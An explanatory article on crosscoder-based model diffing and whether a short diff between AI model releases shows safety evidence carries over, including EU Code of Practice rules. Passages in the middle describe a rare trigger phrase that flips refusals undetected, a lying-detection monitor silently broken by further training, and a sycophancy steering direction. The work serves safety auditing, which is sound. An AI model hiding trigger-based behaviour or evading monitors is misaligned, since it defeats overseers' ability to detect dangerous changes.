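# Whether few changed features between two AI model releases show that behaviour has stayed the same

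## How two versions of a model are compared feature by feature

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often replace these models, and each time they have to decide how much of their safety evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. They can repeat every test, and they can also look inside both versions and list what differs, which researchers call model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares this to the way programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code.

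A feature-level diff lists the internal features that seem to be present in only one version of a model or to have changed between the two. A computer can list every altered line between two versions of source code, but researchers must estimate a language model's features before they can compare them, and any mistakes in the estimates end up in the diff. When the diff is short, people may infer that the new version behaves enough like its predecessor for the earlier safety evidence to carry over. Judging this claim of behavioural continuity requires some knowledge of how the diff is made.

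The main tool, the crosscoder, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues presented it in October 2024 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note that they asked readers to treat like results shown at a lab meeting. Most later methods are variations on its design or responses to it.

### Activations, features and superposition

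A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and this vector is the activation. Its length depends on the architecture: 4,096 numbers in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and 2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B, two openly available models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because one of them may rise for several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A feature, in this sense, is a direction taken to stand for one concept, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present:

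$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength, which is zero for most features on most tokens.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other features active on the same input.

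A plane can hold three features tolerably well if they rarely occur together. The features can be represented by three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a readout along the second arrow gives −0.5 instead of 0, and replacing negative readings with zero removes the error. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, while the third reads −1, which still becomes 0. Such errors are rare when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at any one time. Researchers also use this sparsity to recover the features' directions.

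### Rewriting an activation as a sparse sum

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of one model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength $f_j(x)$ for each entry $j$ of a learned dictionary, where $x$ is the text up to the current token. Its second half, the decoder, holds one vector $d_j$ per entry and adds the vectors up:

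$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j \cdot h(x) + b_j\right)$$

$$h(x) = \underbrace{\sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b}_{\hat h(x)} + \varepsilon(x)$$

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, $e_j$ is the encoder's vector for entry $j$, and $b_j$ and $b$ are constants. The sum $\hat h(x)$ is the reconstruction, and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum leaves out. The second equation is exact only because it includes this error.

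Training has to balance a faithful reconstruction against a short sum. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible on average:

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h(x) - \hat h(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\, \lVert d_j \rVert$$

The double bars denote the length, or norm, of a vector. The first term penalises error and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. The factor $\lVert d_j \rVert$ prevents training from reducing the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

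Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The term is deliberately different from "feature" because the training procedure produces latents, and a latent may not match a feature that the model really uses. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and describe what those texts share. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the ten strongest examples to a language model, which writes the description. A language model then uses that description to sort twenty texts, half of them strong examples and half random. If it sorts at least 80% correctly, they count the latent as interpretable.

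The usual score for the dictionary as a whole is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \hat h(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled tokens and $\bar h$ the average activation. If activations scatter around their mean with a variance of 50, and the mean squared error of the reconstruction is 10, the fraction is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A perfect dictionary scores 1. One that always returned the average activation would score 0.

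These comparisons don't show whether a latent affects what the model does, so researchers test that by steering. They add the latent's decoder vector to the activation, or subtract it, while the model runs, and watch how the text changes. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's version, a steering strength of 1 adds the latent at the highest value it reached in their training text.

Changes in output also need a measure that does not rely on someone reading the text. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the next token:

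$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ give every token $t$ the same probability, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both versions of a model at once. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would mean matching their latents afterwards, which is awkward because two training runs may divide up the activations differently, even where the models agree.

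To compare two versions of a model, researchers first run the same text through both and record each token's activation at the same layer, usually one near the middle. If the versions split text into tokens identically, the activations can be paired one to one. Where the tokens differ, as when one model has the single token "1989" and the other has "198" followed by "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken widen the window of tokens until both sides cover the same text, then pair the activations at the final token on each side. Their comparisons used 100 million such pairs, half from web pages and half from chat conversations. They also rescaled the activations so that a model with larger ones would not dominate the training.

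The encoder then reads both members of the pair and produces a single strength for each latent:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{old}} \cdot h^{\text{old}}(x) + e_j^{\text{new}} \cdot h^{\text{new}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

This is the step on which the comparison rests. There is one $f_j(x)$ for the two models, so a latent is by construction active on the same tokens in both. What may differ is the vector that it contributes to each. There are accordingly two decoders:

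$$\hat h^{\text{old}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{old}} + b^{\text{old}}$$

$$\hat h^{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

A crosscoder can represent a concept with one latent even when the concept's direction differs between the two models. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to track features across the layers of a single model, where their directions change from layer to layer, and also applied it to pairs of models.

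Training minimises both reconstruction errors together with a penalty on activity:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \lVert h^{\text{old}} - \hat h^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert \right)$$

The penalty adds the norms of a latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model version. This encourages training to shrink a barely useful decoder vector all the way to zero, which produces latents that belong to one model only. A more natural-looking alternative, the norm of the two vectors joined end to end, barely penalizes a small vector when the other is large. For example, if a latent's decoder norm is 3 in the new version and 0.1 in the old, the old version's vector adds 0.1 to the separate sum but raises the joint norm only from 3 to $\sqrt{9.01}$, or about 3.002.

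This is the L1 crosscoder, named after its penalty, which adds up sizes. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a second way of enforcing sparsity, BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of $n$ text positions and a target of $k$ active latents per position, training keeps only the $n \times k$ largest values of $f_j (\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert)$ across the batch and sets the rest to zero. A difficult token may therefore use more than $k$ latents and an easy one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, chosen to keep the average at $k$. Minder and colleagues set $k$ to 100, and Jiralerspong and Bricken set it to 200. BatchTopK does not directly penalise the decoder norms, which matters because researchers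 examine those norms next.

### Labelling a latent as shared or exclusive

If a latent helps to reconstruct the new version's activations and is useless for the old one's, training should leave it with a long decoder vector on one side and a very short one on the other. The relative decoder norm turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

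Some invented values show how it works.

| Latent | Norm in old version | Norm in new version | Relative decoder norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.52 | shared |
| B | 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.975 | exclusive to the new version |
| C | 1.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | exclusive to the old version |
| D | 0.30 | 1.70 | 0.85 | depends on the cut-off |

Whether latent D counts as exclusive to one model depends on the cutoffs and the formula. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive if it scores above 0.95 or below 0.05, so D would not count. Jiralerspong and Bricken used cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.2 in tests on synthetic data, and D would count under those. Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. D then scores 0.91, just inside their exclusive range of 0.9 to 1. Their shared range is 0.4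 to 0.6, and they don't label latents that fall between the ranges.

A shared latent may still have changed between models, because the relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of its two decoder vectors, not their directions. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles score exactly 0.5, the most shared score possible, even though the latent contributes something different to each model. To catch such cases, researchers compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret shared latents with low similarity as "same features, used differently", and a diff that lists only model-exclusive latents omits them.

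A latent can also be labelled exclusive to one version when both versions have the concept. This may happen if both represent the concept along the same direction, but on different texts. A single strength $f_j(x)$ cannot match both patterns, so training may produce two exclusive latents, one per version. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one whose pattern of activity has shifted. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a related distinction between representation and concept. On their account, an exclusive latent marks a direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other model, though that model may still have the concept.

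### Three other designs

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, compares two models by fine-tuning one ordinary dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on the old model and ordinary text. The fine-tuning follows two separate routes. One adds the new training data and then switches to the new model, and the other makes the same changes in the opposite order. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its decoder vector turns at each step. A latent that turns sharply in the second step of both routes, which they defined as a cosine similarity below 0.7, is a candidate for something the model acquired from the new data. The method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the training data that separates them. A general rotation of the whole representation can also be mistaken for a meaningful change.

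Another approach is to feed the same text to both versions, compute the difference in activations $h^{\text{new}}(x) - h^{\text{old}}(x)$ for every token, and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on these differences. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary uses no capacity on it and researchers have no shared latents to sort out. Each latent represents a direction in which the new version differs from the old, including directions that the new version suppresses. The subtraction makes sense only if the two activation spaces have the same dimensions and roughly the same layout, as they normally do when one model is a further-trained copy of the other.

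The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken starts from a complaint about the standard version: a latent that serves both models reduces two errors at once, so joint training favours shared latents over exclusive ones. Their remedy is to divide the dictionary before training into three sets, $I_{\text{old}}$, $I_{\text{new}}$ and $I_{\text{shared}}$. Each model's activations pass only through its own set and the shared one:

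$$L_{\text{DFC}} = \Big\lVert h^{\text{old}} - \sum_{j \in I_{\text{old}} \cup I_{\text{shared}}} f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}} \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^{\text{new}} - \sum_{j \in I_{\text{new}} \cup I_{\text{shared}}} f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}} \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term only revives latents that have stopped firing. A latent in $I_{\text{new}}$ has a decoder norm of exactly zero for the old version, and the old version's reconstruction error does not affect it during training. The main experiments reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, or 6,554 latents out of 131,072, and left 117,964 shared. Because the number of exclusive latents is fixed before training, two nearly identical models would get the same 6,554 each as two very different ones. The count is informative about the models only after researchers have filtered out the latents that never fire, make no sense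 or have no effect under steering.

### What "a small diff" can mean

People who call a diff small may mean that it has few exclusive latents, such as 100 in a dictionary of 131,072, which is less than 0.1%. That count depends on the size of the dictionary and the cut-off as well as on the models. With a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, it also depends on the size of the reserved sets.

A report of little change between two versions may mean that the decoder vectors of the latents listed as changed are short, or that those of the shared latents have barely moved. A latent contributes its strength times its decoder vector to an activation, so a short vector can still make a large difference on tokens where the strength is high.

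"Few changed features" may also mean that the listed latents account for a small share of the variance in the activations, averaged over all the text in the sample. This share depends as much on how often the latents are active as on how large their effect is when they are.

A diff can be small by one measure and large by another. Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 50. One diff has a single latent, which is active on one token in 10,000 and shifts the activation there by a vector of length 10. Its mean squared contribution is 100/10,000 = 0.01, or 0.02% of the variance. A second diff has 500 latents, each active on one token in 100 with a shift of length 0.5. If their contributions do not overlap, they total 500 × 0.25/100 = 1.25, or 2.5% of the variance. The first diff has fewer latents and a mean squared contribution 125 times smaller, but on the rare token where its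 latent is active, it moves the activation by 10, which is more than the activation's typical distance from the mean (about 7).

These measurements all concern activations. To measure the effect on output, Minder and colleagues take the old version's activation at the chosen layer, add the new version's contributions from the listed latents, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the new version. They then compute the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the new version's own. If the divergence is far lower than when nothing is added, the listed latents carry much of the difference that reaches the output from that layer. Because both runs use the new version's later layers, this test can't detect a change confined to those layers.

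## The argument from a short list of changes to safe continuity

A developer may test one version of a model, judge it safe enough to release, and then find that the list of changes between it and its successor is short, by whichever measure the developer prefers. A short list is not enough to show that behaviour has stayed the same. That claim is also ambiguous, because "behaves enough like the old version" can mean at least three things.

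### What continuity can mean

One claim is that the two versions give similar outputs on average. If $D$ is some collection of inputs and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, the claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

A second claim is that the new version shows no new severe behaviour on any input it may receive. Severe behaviour means behaviour the developer would not accept even rarely, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. One input that produces new severe behaviour is enough to refute this claim, however closely the versions agree on other inputs.

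The third is that the earlier safety evidence is still valid, so the developer's test results on the old version support the same conclusions about the new one.

Average similarity does not rule out new severe behaviour. Suppose an update changes the model's behaviour only when a request contains a particular phrase, which happens once in a million requests. On those requests, the old version refuses with probability 0.999 and the new one with probability 0.001, and any answer other than a refusal is dangerous. The KL divergence on those requests is about 6.9, so the average over all requests is about 0.0000069. A second update only makes the model's style slightly more formal, with a divergence of 0.01 on every request. This update is harmless, but its average divergence is about 1,450 times larger. At ten million requests a day, the first update produces about ten dangerous answers daily.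 The developer could catch it by setting $\epsilon$ below 0.0000069, but then the style change would fail too, along with practically every other update.

Evidence can also go out of date while behaviour stays the same. Suppose the developer relies partly on a monitor, a small classifier that checks the old version's activations for signs that the model is lying. Further training could rotate the direction the monitor uses and adjust the later layers to match, without changing any output. The monitor might then stop working on the new version, and the old evidence for its reliability would no longer apply. Conversely, a new version that answers everything in a different tone may differ greatly from the old one on average, while an old finding that the model can't help with weapons design still holds.

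A developer who wants to reuse old test results has to claim that they are still valid. Most safety evidence concerns severe behaviour, so this claim usually requires that no new severe behaviour has appeared.

### The premises

To get from a short diff to that conclusion, the argument needs three premises:

1. Completeness: the diff lists every relevant change, including changes in how the model uses a feature that both versions have.
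2. Small effects: few changed features mean little changed behaviour.
3. Coverage: the inputs on which researchers compared the versions stand for the inputs that the new version will meet in use.

If the list is incomplete, it can be short even though the model has changed a great deal. Suppose both versions have a feature for requests about explosives, and it points in the same direction in each. In the old version, later layers use the feature to produce a refusal, but in the new version they don't. The feature would not appear on a list of model-exclusive latents because both versions share it.

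Even a complete list of changed features proves little about whether behaviour has stayed the same, unless we also assume that each change has a small effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed it, the model tried to provide text it would normally withhold, although it mostly made the text up. If the next release differed only in lacking this feature, a complete list would have one entry, even though the model could respond differently to requests for copyrighted text.

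Coverage can fail even when the other two premises hold. A random sample of 100,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of containing the one-in-a-million phrase from the earlier example. If the phrase is missing, researchers may correctly find almost no differences in their sample.

How much the argument proves depends on how strictly one interprets "coverage". With a random sample of real requests, the premises can support the claim that the two releases behave similarly on average. They can rule out new severe behaviour only if the sample includes every kind of input that might trigger it, including inputs that attackers have not yet thought of.

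Developers act on probabilities, so they don't need to be certain of the premises. But someone who is 90% confident in each of the three premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% confident that all three hold. The other 27% is the probability that at least one premise is false, in which case the diff has not shown the update to be safe. The update may still be safe in that case, so 27% is not the probability that it is dangerous.

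### The case for trusting a short diff

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with software. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post that presents Jiralerspong and Bricken's method to a general audience, gives the example of an update that changes 50 lines of a million-line program. No programmer would audit the whole program to approve that update.

In the same post, Anthropic likens comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself to checking next year's edition of an encyclopedia. Nearly all the entries match those in the trusted current edition, so the editor uses a change tracker and checks only the new ones, which are "the only place new errors could have been introduced".

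If models were like encyclopedias, the argument would be very strong, because all three premises would hold almost automatically. A change tracker compares the text character by character, so an entry it leaves unmarked is certainly the same as before. A new entry on volcanoes can't alter the wording of the entry on Vienna. And the editor compares the whole of both editions, so the comparison doesn't depend on a sample.

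Even in software, a short list of changes does not guarantee that the rest of the program behaves as before. An unchanged line can behave differently after an update because a changed line passes it a different value, which is one reason programmers rerun old tests after small edits. Language models have the same problem, since each layer works on the output of earlier layers. They also have no equivalent of the character-by-character comparison that finds every edit to a program's code, because their features are only estimates.

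Anthropic's extension of the encyclopedia analogy shows how a list of changes can be incomplete. To describe models with different architectures, Anthropic imagines a French edition of the encyclopedia and a bilingual dictionary that translates *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". Because the dictionary lists the two words as a match, the editor overlooks an article that needed checking. The example illustrates the standard crosscoder's bias towards shared latents, which the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is meant to reduce.

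A better argument than the analogies for trusting a short diff is that many updates start from the old version's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Further training can therefore build on mechanisms that already work, and may need to adjust them only slightly. On this view, most updates leave most of the model unchanged, and researchers should expect a short diff.

An experiment by Jiralerspong and Bricken indirectly supports part of this view by showing how much even unrelated models can have in common. They took a direction in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They had found this direction without the crosscoder, and its cosine similarity with every Llama decoder vector was at most 0.38, so it was not a copy of any one latent's vector. They then picked the shared latents whose Llama decoder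 vectors were closest to it and took a weighted average of the same latents' decoder vectors for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

If models from two different companies share this much, successive versions from one developer plausibly share more. But the experiment doesn't measure how much of either model the shared latents fail to capture, and it doesn't compare a model before and after an update.

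If updates mainly adjust existing mechanisms, many important changes will be in how the new version uses features that the old version already had. A list of new features would then be short whether the update was harmless or harmful. So although this view of updates is the best reason to expect small effects, it is also a reason to doubt that the list is complete, unless the diff covers changes in how features are used.

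### Directing scrutiny and waiving it

The method's developers claim much less for it than this argument requires. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it a "high-recall pre-screening tool", and Anthropic warns that it is "not a silver bullet". Recall is the share of real changes that a method finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms to get higher recall, because in a safety audit a missed feature is worse than a spurious one that later checks can remove.

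The later checks are a large part of the work because a single diff can list thousands of features, and most of those that Jiralerspong and Bricken's method marks as exclusive do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They first searched the automated descriptions for potentially concerning features, then steered the models with those features and ran further evaluations. They recommend that auditors use this "screen-and-verify" procedure alongside the usual behavioural tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

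They also report that the method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, as in the encyclopedia analogy. This finding comes from preliminary experiments, and they leave a full investigation to future work. When Anthropic published the post in March 2026, the researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models, the most advanced available.

Reviewers can use the diff to decide where to look, and this can help them find problems that the ordinary tests would have missed. Anthropic suggests, for example, that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 before release. But a developer who waives scrutiny because the diff is short is using it to replace tests that might have found a problem.

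Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates contain a dangerous change. The full set of tests finds it 90% of the time, and reviewers working from a diff find it 80% of the time. Suppose also that the tests and the reviewers miss such changes independently of each other.

| What the developer relies on | Chance that a dangerous change is present and goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
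| Tests and diff | 5% × 10% × 20% = 0.1% |
| Diff only | 5% × 20% = 1% |

Adding the diff to the tests cuts the risk to a fifth, while replacing the tests with the diff doubles it. To drop the tests without adding risk, a developer would have to know that the diff finds at least 90% of dangerous changes. That would be hard to establish because, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, there is no list of a real model's true exclusive concepts to check against. The calculation depends only on the chance that reviewers would find a dangerous change if there were one, not on the length of the diff.

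Limited budgets blur the distinction in practice. Anthropic hopes that diffs will help auditors direct limited safety resources to the changes that matter most, but time spent on a listed feature can't be spent on anything else. A developer who finds extra resources for the diff can keep every old test, while one who drops tests to make room for it depends on the three premises for whatever those tests covered.

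### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

European rules already attach consequences to claims that one model is as safe as another. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and these companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

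The part that matters here deals with systemic risks, which include attacks with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, relax some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The company makes this judgement separately for each risk. The model may qualify if it meets three conditions, which Appendix 2.2 of the chapter sets out:

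1. After going through the process of identifying risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm, compared with the reference model.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
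3. The company knows of no differences in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (for example, access to tools) or safety mitigations that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The reference model must meet conditions too. Either it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the company's report on it. The company must also know enough about the model, as it is presumed to if it developed the model itself, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. So an older model can serve as the standard of comparison without having gone through the chapter's full assessment.

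If a model qualifies, the company does not have to arrange independent external evaluations of the risk in question before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the report's regular six-monthly updates. It still has to assess the model's risks before release and justify, in its report to the AI Office, the claim that the model and its reference meet the conditions.

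METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates advanced models, shows how a developer might apply the rule. Its hypothetical developer may reduce external evaluation and monitoring, and may run lighter evaluations mainly to confirm that the new model stays within established bounds. The chapter does not list lighter internal evaluations among the exemptions, and METR cautions that its example may not fully adhere to the code. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the limits on publication because they reduce outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices. Outsiders may therefore have little material for checking a company's claim that two models are similar.

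The chapter also lets companies reuse parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate", which is close to the claim that old evidence remains valid. A company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier justification. The chapter's examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. When such a change is deliberate, the company must finish updating the report before releasing the change. A company might offer a short diff as evidence that its latest round of training changed nothing material.

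The conditions do not mention comparing internal features, and a short diff could not replace the benchmarks. It could serve under the third condition as evidence about differences in the model's propensities or capabilities. Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters expect companies to give evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate, so they clearly allow for evidence from inside a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, words two of the conditions differently. It requires the benchmarks to measure both general and risk-specific capabilities, and it omits architecture and affordances from the list of differences. It does not mention internal comparison either.

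A diff could more easily refute a claim of similarity than establish one. If it revealed a feature that reviewers could reasonably foresee increasing a systemic risk, the company would know of a relevant difference and could no longer meet the third condition. A diff without such a feature would not help show that the other two conditions were met, and would support the third only to the extent that the comparison could detect relevant differences. A company that looks less carefully will also know of fewer differences. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information, but do not specify how wide.

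## Changed features that the comparison fails to list

The first premise, that the diff is complete, is hard to test. Researchers can measure how much a method misses only when they know what differs between two models, as they do with artificial data and with models they have deliberately altered. For other models, they can at least repeat the comparison and see whether the list stays the same.

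### Why training favours shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the bias towards shared latents to the limited room in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces two reconstruction errors. For example, if representing a concept in one version lowers the error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty, an exclusive latent lowers the loss by 3 and a shared latent lowers it by 6. Training keeps both latents if the dictionary has room for them, but only the shared one if there is room for just one.

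An exclusive latent can still compete if it is active more often, for example by covering several unrelated concepts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned copy, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to texts with nothing obvious in common. Exclusive latents were also more active in a test on artificial activations with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but with 450 true features and 4,096 latents the two kinds were about equally active. Comparisons of real models resemble the case with fewer latents per feature, because even the largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a model represents. If a latent mixes a rare dangerous concept with several harmless ones, a reviewer may dismiss it as noise.

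BatchTopK removes the penalty but keeps some of the bias. The ranking that Minder and colleagues used counts both decoder norms, so a latent with a norm of 1 in each version scores twice as high as an equally strong one with a norm of 1 in only one version. The shared latent is therefore more likely to be kept. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples. The resulting changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so most of the limited number of latents that can be active are shared ones.

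A diff can list few changed features even when the two models are very different. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies and differ in architecture and training. They measured each latent's relative decoder norm, where 1 means exclusive to Llama and 0 means exclusive to Qwen. The median was 0.88 among the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama and 0.17 among the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen. With cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05, fewer than 500 of the 131,072 latents, or less than 0.4%, would count as exclusive. Those cut-offs suit this crosscoder badly because they were designed for L1 crosscoders, whose penalty pushes short vectors towards zero, but a developer who used them anyway would get a short diff.

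### A test with 102 known differences

To measure recall directly, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations for two imaginary models. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked, making 102 exclusive concepts. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concept directions through a random linear map with a small shift. They also added a little noise to both models' activations.

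They then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. The first was the standard design, and the second was their own Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. The third adapted a proposal by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which designates a tenth of the dictionary as shared, gives those latents identical decoder vectors in both models and lets them be active more often. The shared latents are meant to represent what the models have in common, so that the rest of the dictionary can represent differences.

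A crosscoder counted as having recovered a concept if one of its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true direction. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06, so chance matches are practically impossible.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered the largest share of the exclusive concepts. Its lead was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the most realistic setting. In that setting, no design can give every concept its own latent. With 1,024 latents for 2,048 concepts, for example, about half the concepts have to go without one, and the design affects which ones.

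Higher recall usually came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts that the crosscoder had labelled exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. Reviewers might be able to discard the unmatched latents, because these are likely to be hard to interpret. The mislabelled shared concepts are harder to spot because they look like real features.

All three designs learned the concepts exclusive to one model later in training than the shared ones, although the delay was shorter for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. A team that stops training as soon as the overall reconstruction looks good may therefore list fewer changed features than one that trains for longer on the same two models.

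These results are better for ranking the designs than for predicting their recall on real models. The artificial models match the assumptions of a crosscoder exactly, since they are sums of fixed directions related by a linear map, but a real model may represent some things in other ways. The scoring is also strict in that it counts a concept as missed if two latents represent it together.

### Five runs on the same two models

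Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama and Qwen to see how far their results depended on the training run. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in random seed. The other two reserved 3% and 1%.

| Exclusive feature | Model | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | 4 of 5 |
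| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Qwen | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's political status | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's political status | Qwen | 2 of 5 |
| Falun Gong, origins of COVID-19, South China Sea | Qwen | 1 of 5 each |
| Native American history, conservative attacks on opponents | Llama | 1 of 5 each |

The variation is large even among the three runs that differed only in their seed. Together they found seven features about China in Qwen, but the individual runs found six, three and three of them. The second run found none of the three political features that the other two runs found in Llama. A team that trained only that crosscoder could have concluded that Llama had no distinctive political features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders in general.

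Some of these misses may not matter much. Four of the five features that appeared only once had no clear effect when the researchers steered with them. A broader latent may also cover a missing detail. The third run had no separate latent for Taiwan, for example, but the description of its broad Communist Party latent includes Taiwan's status, so a reviewer would still have known to ask Qwen about Chinese politics.

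The standard crosscoder found one broad latent of this kind, which ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. Its closest counterpart for Llama, a latent for partisan American politics, ranked 6,063rd. A reviewer who read only the top 1,310 latents, the number in the smallest reserved set, would have missed both.

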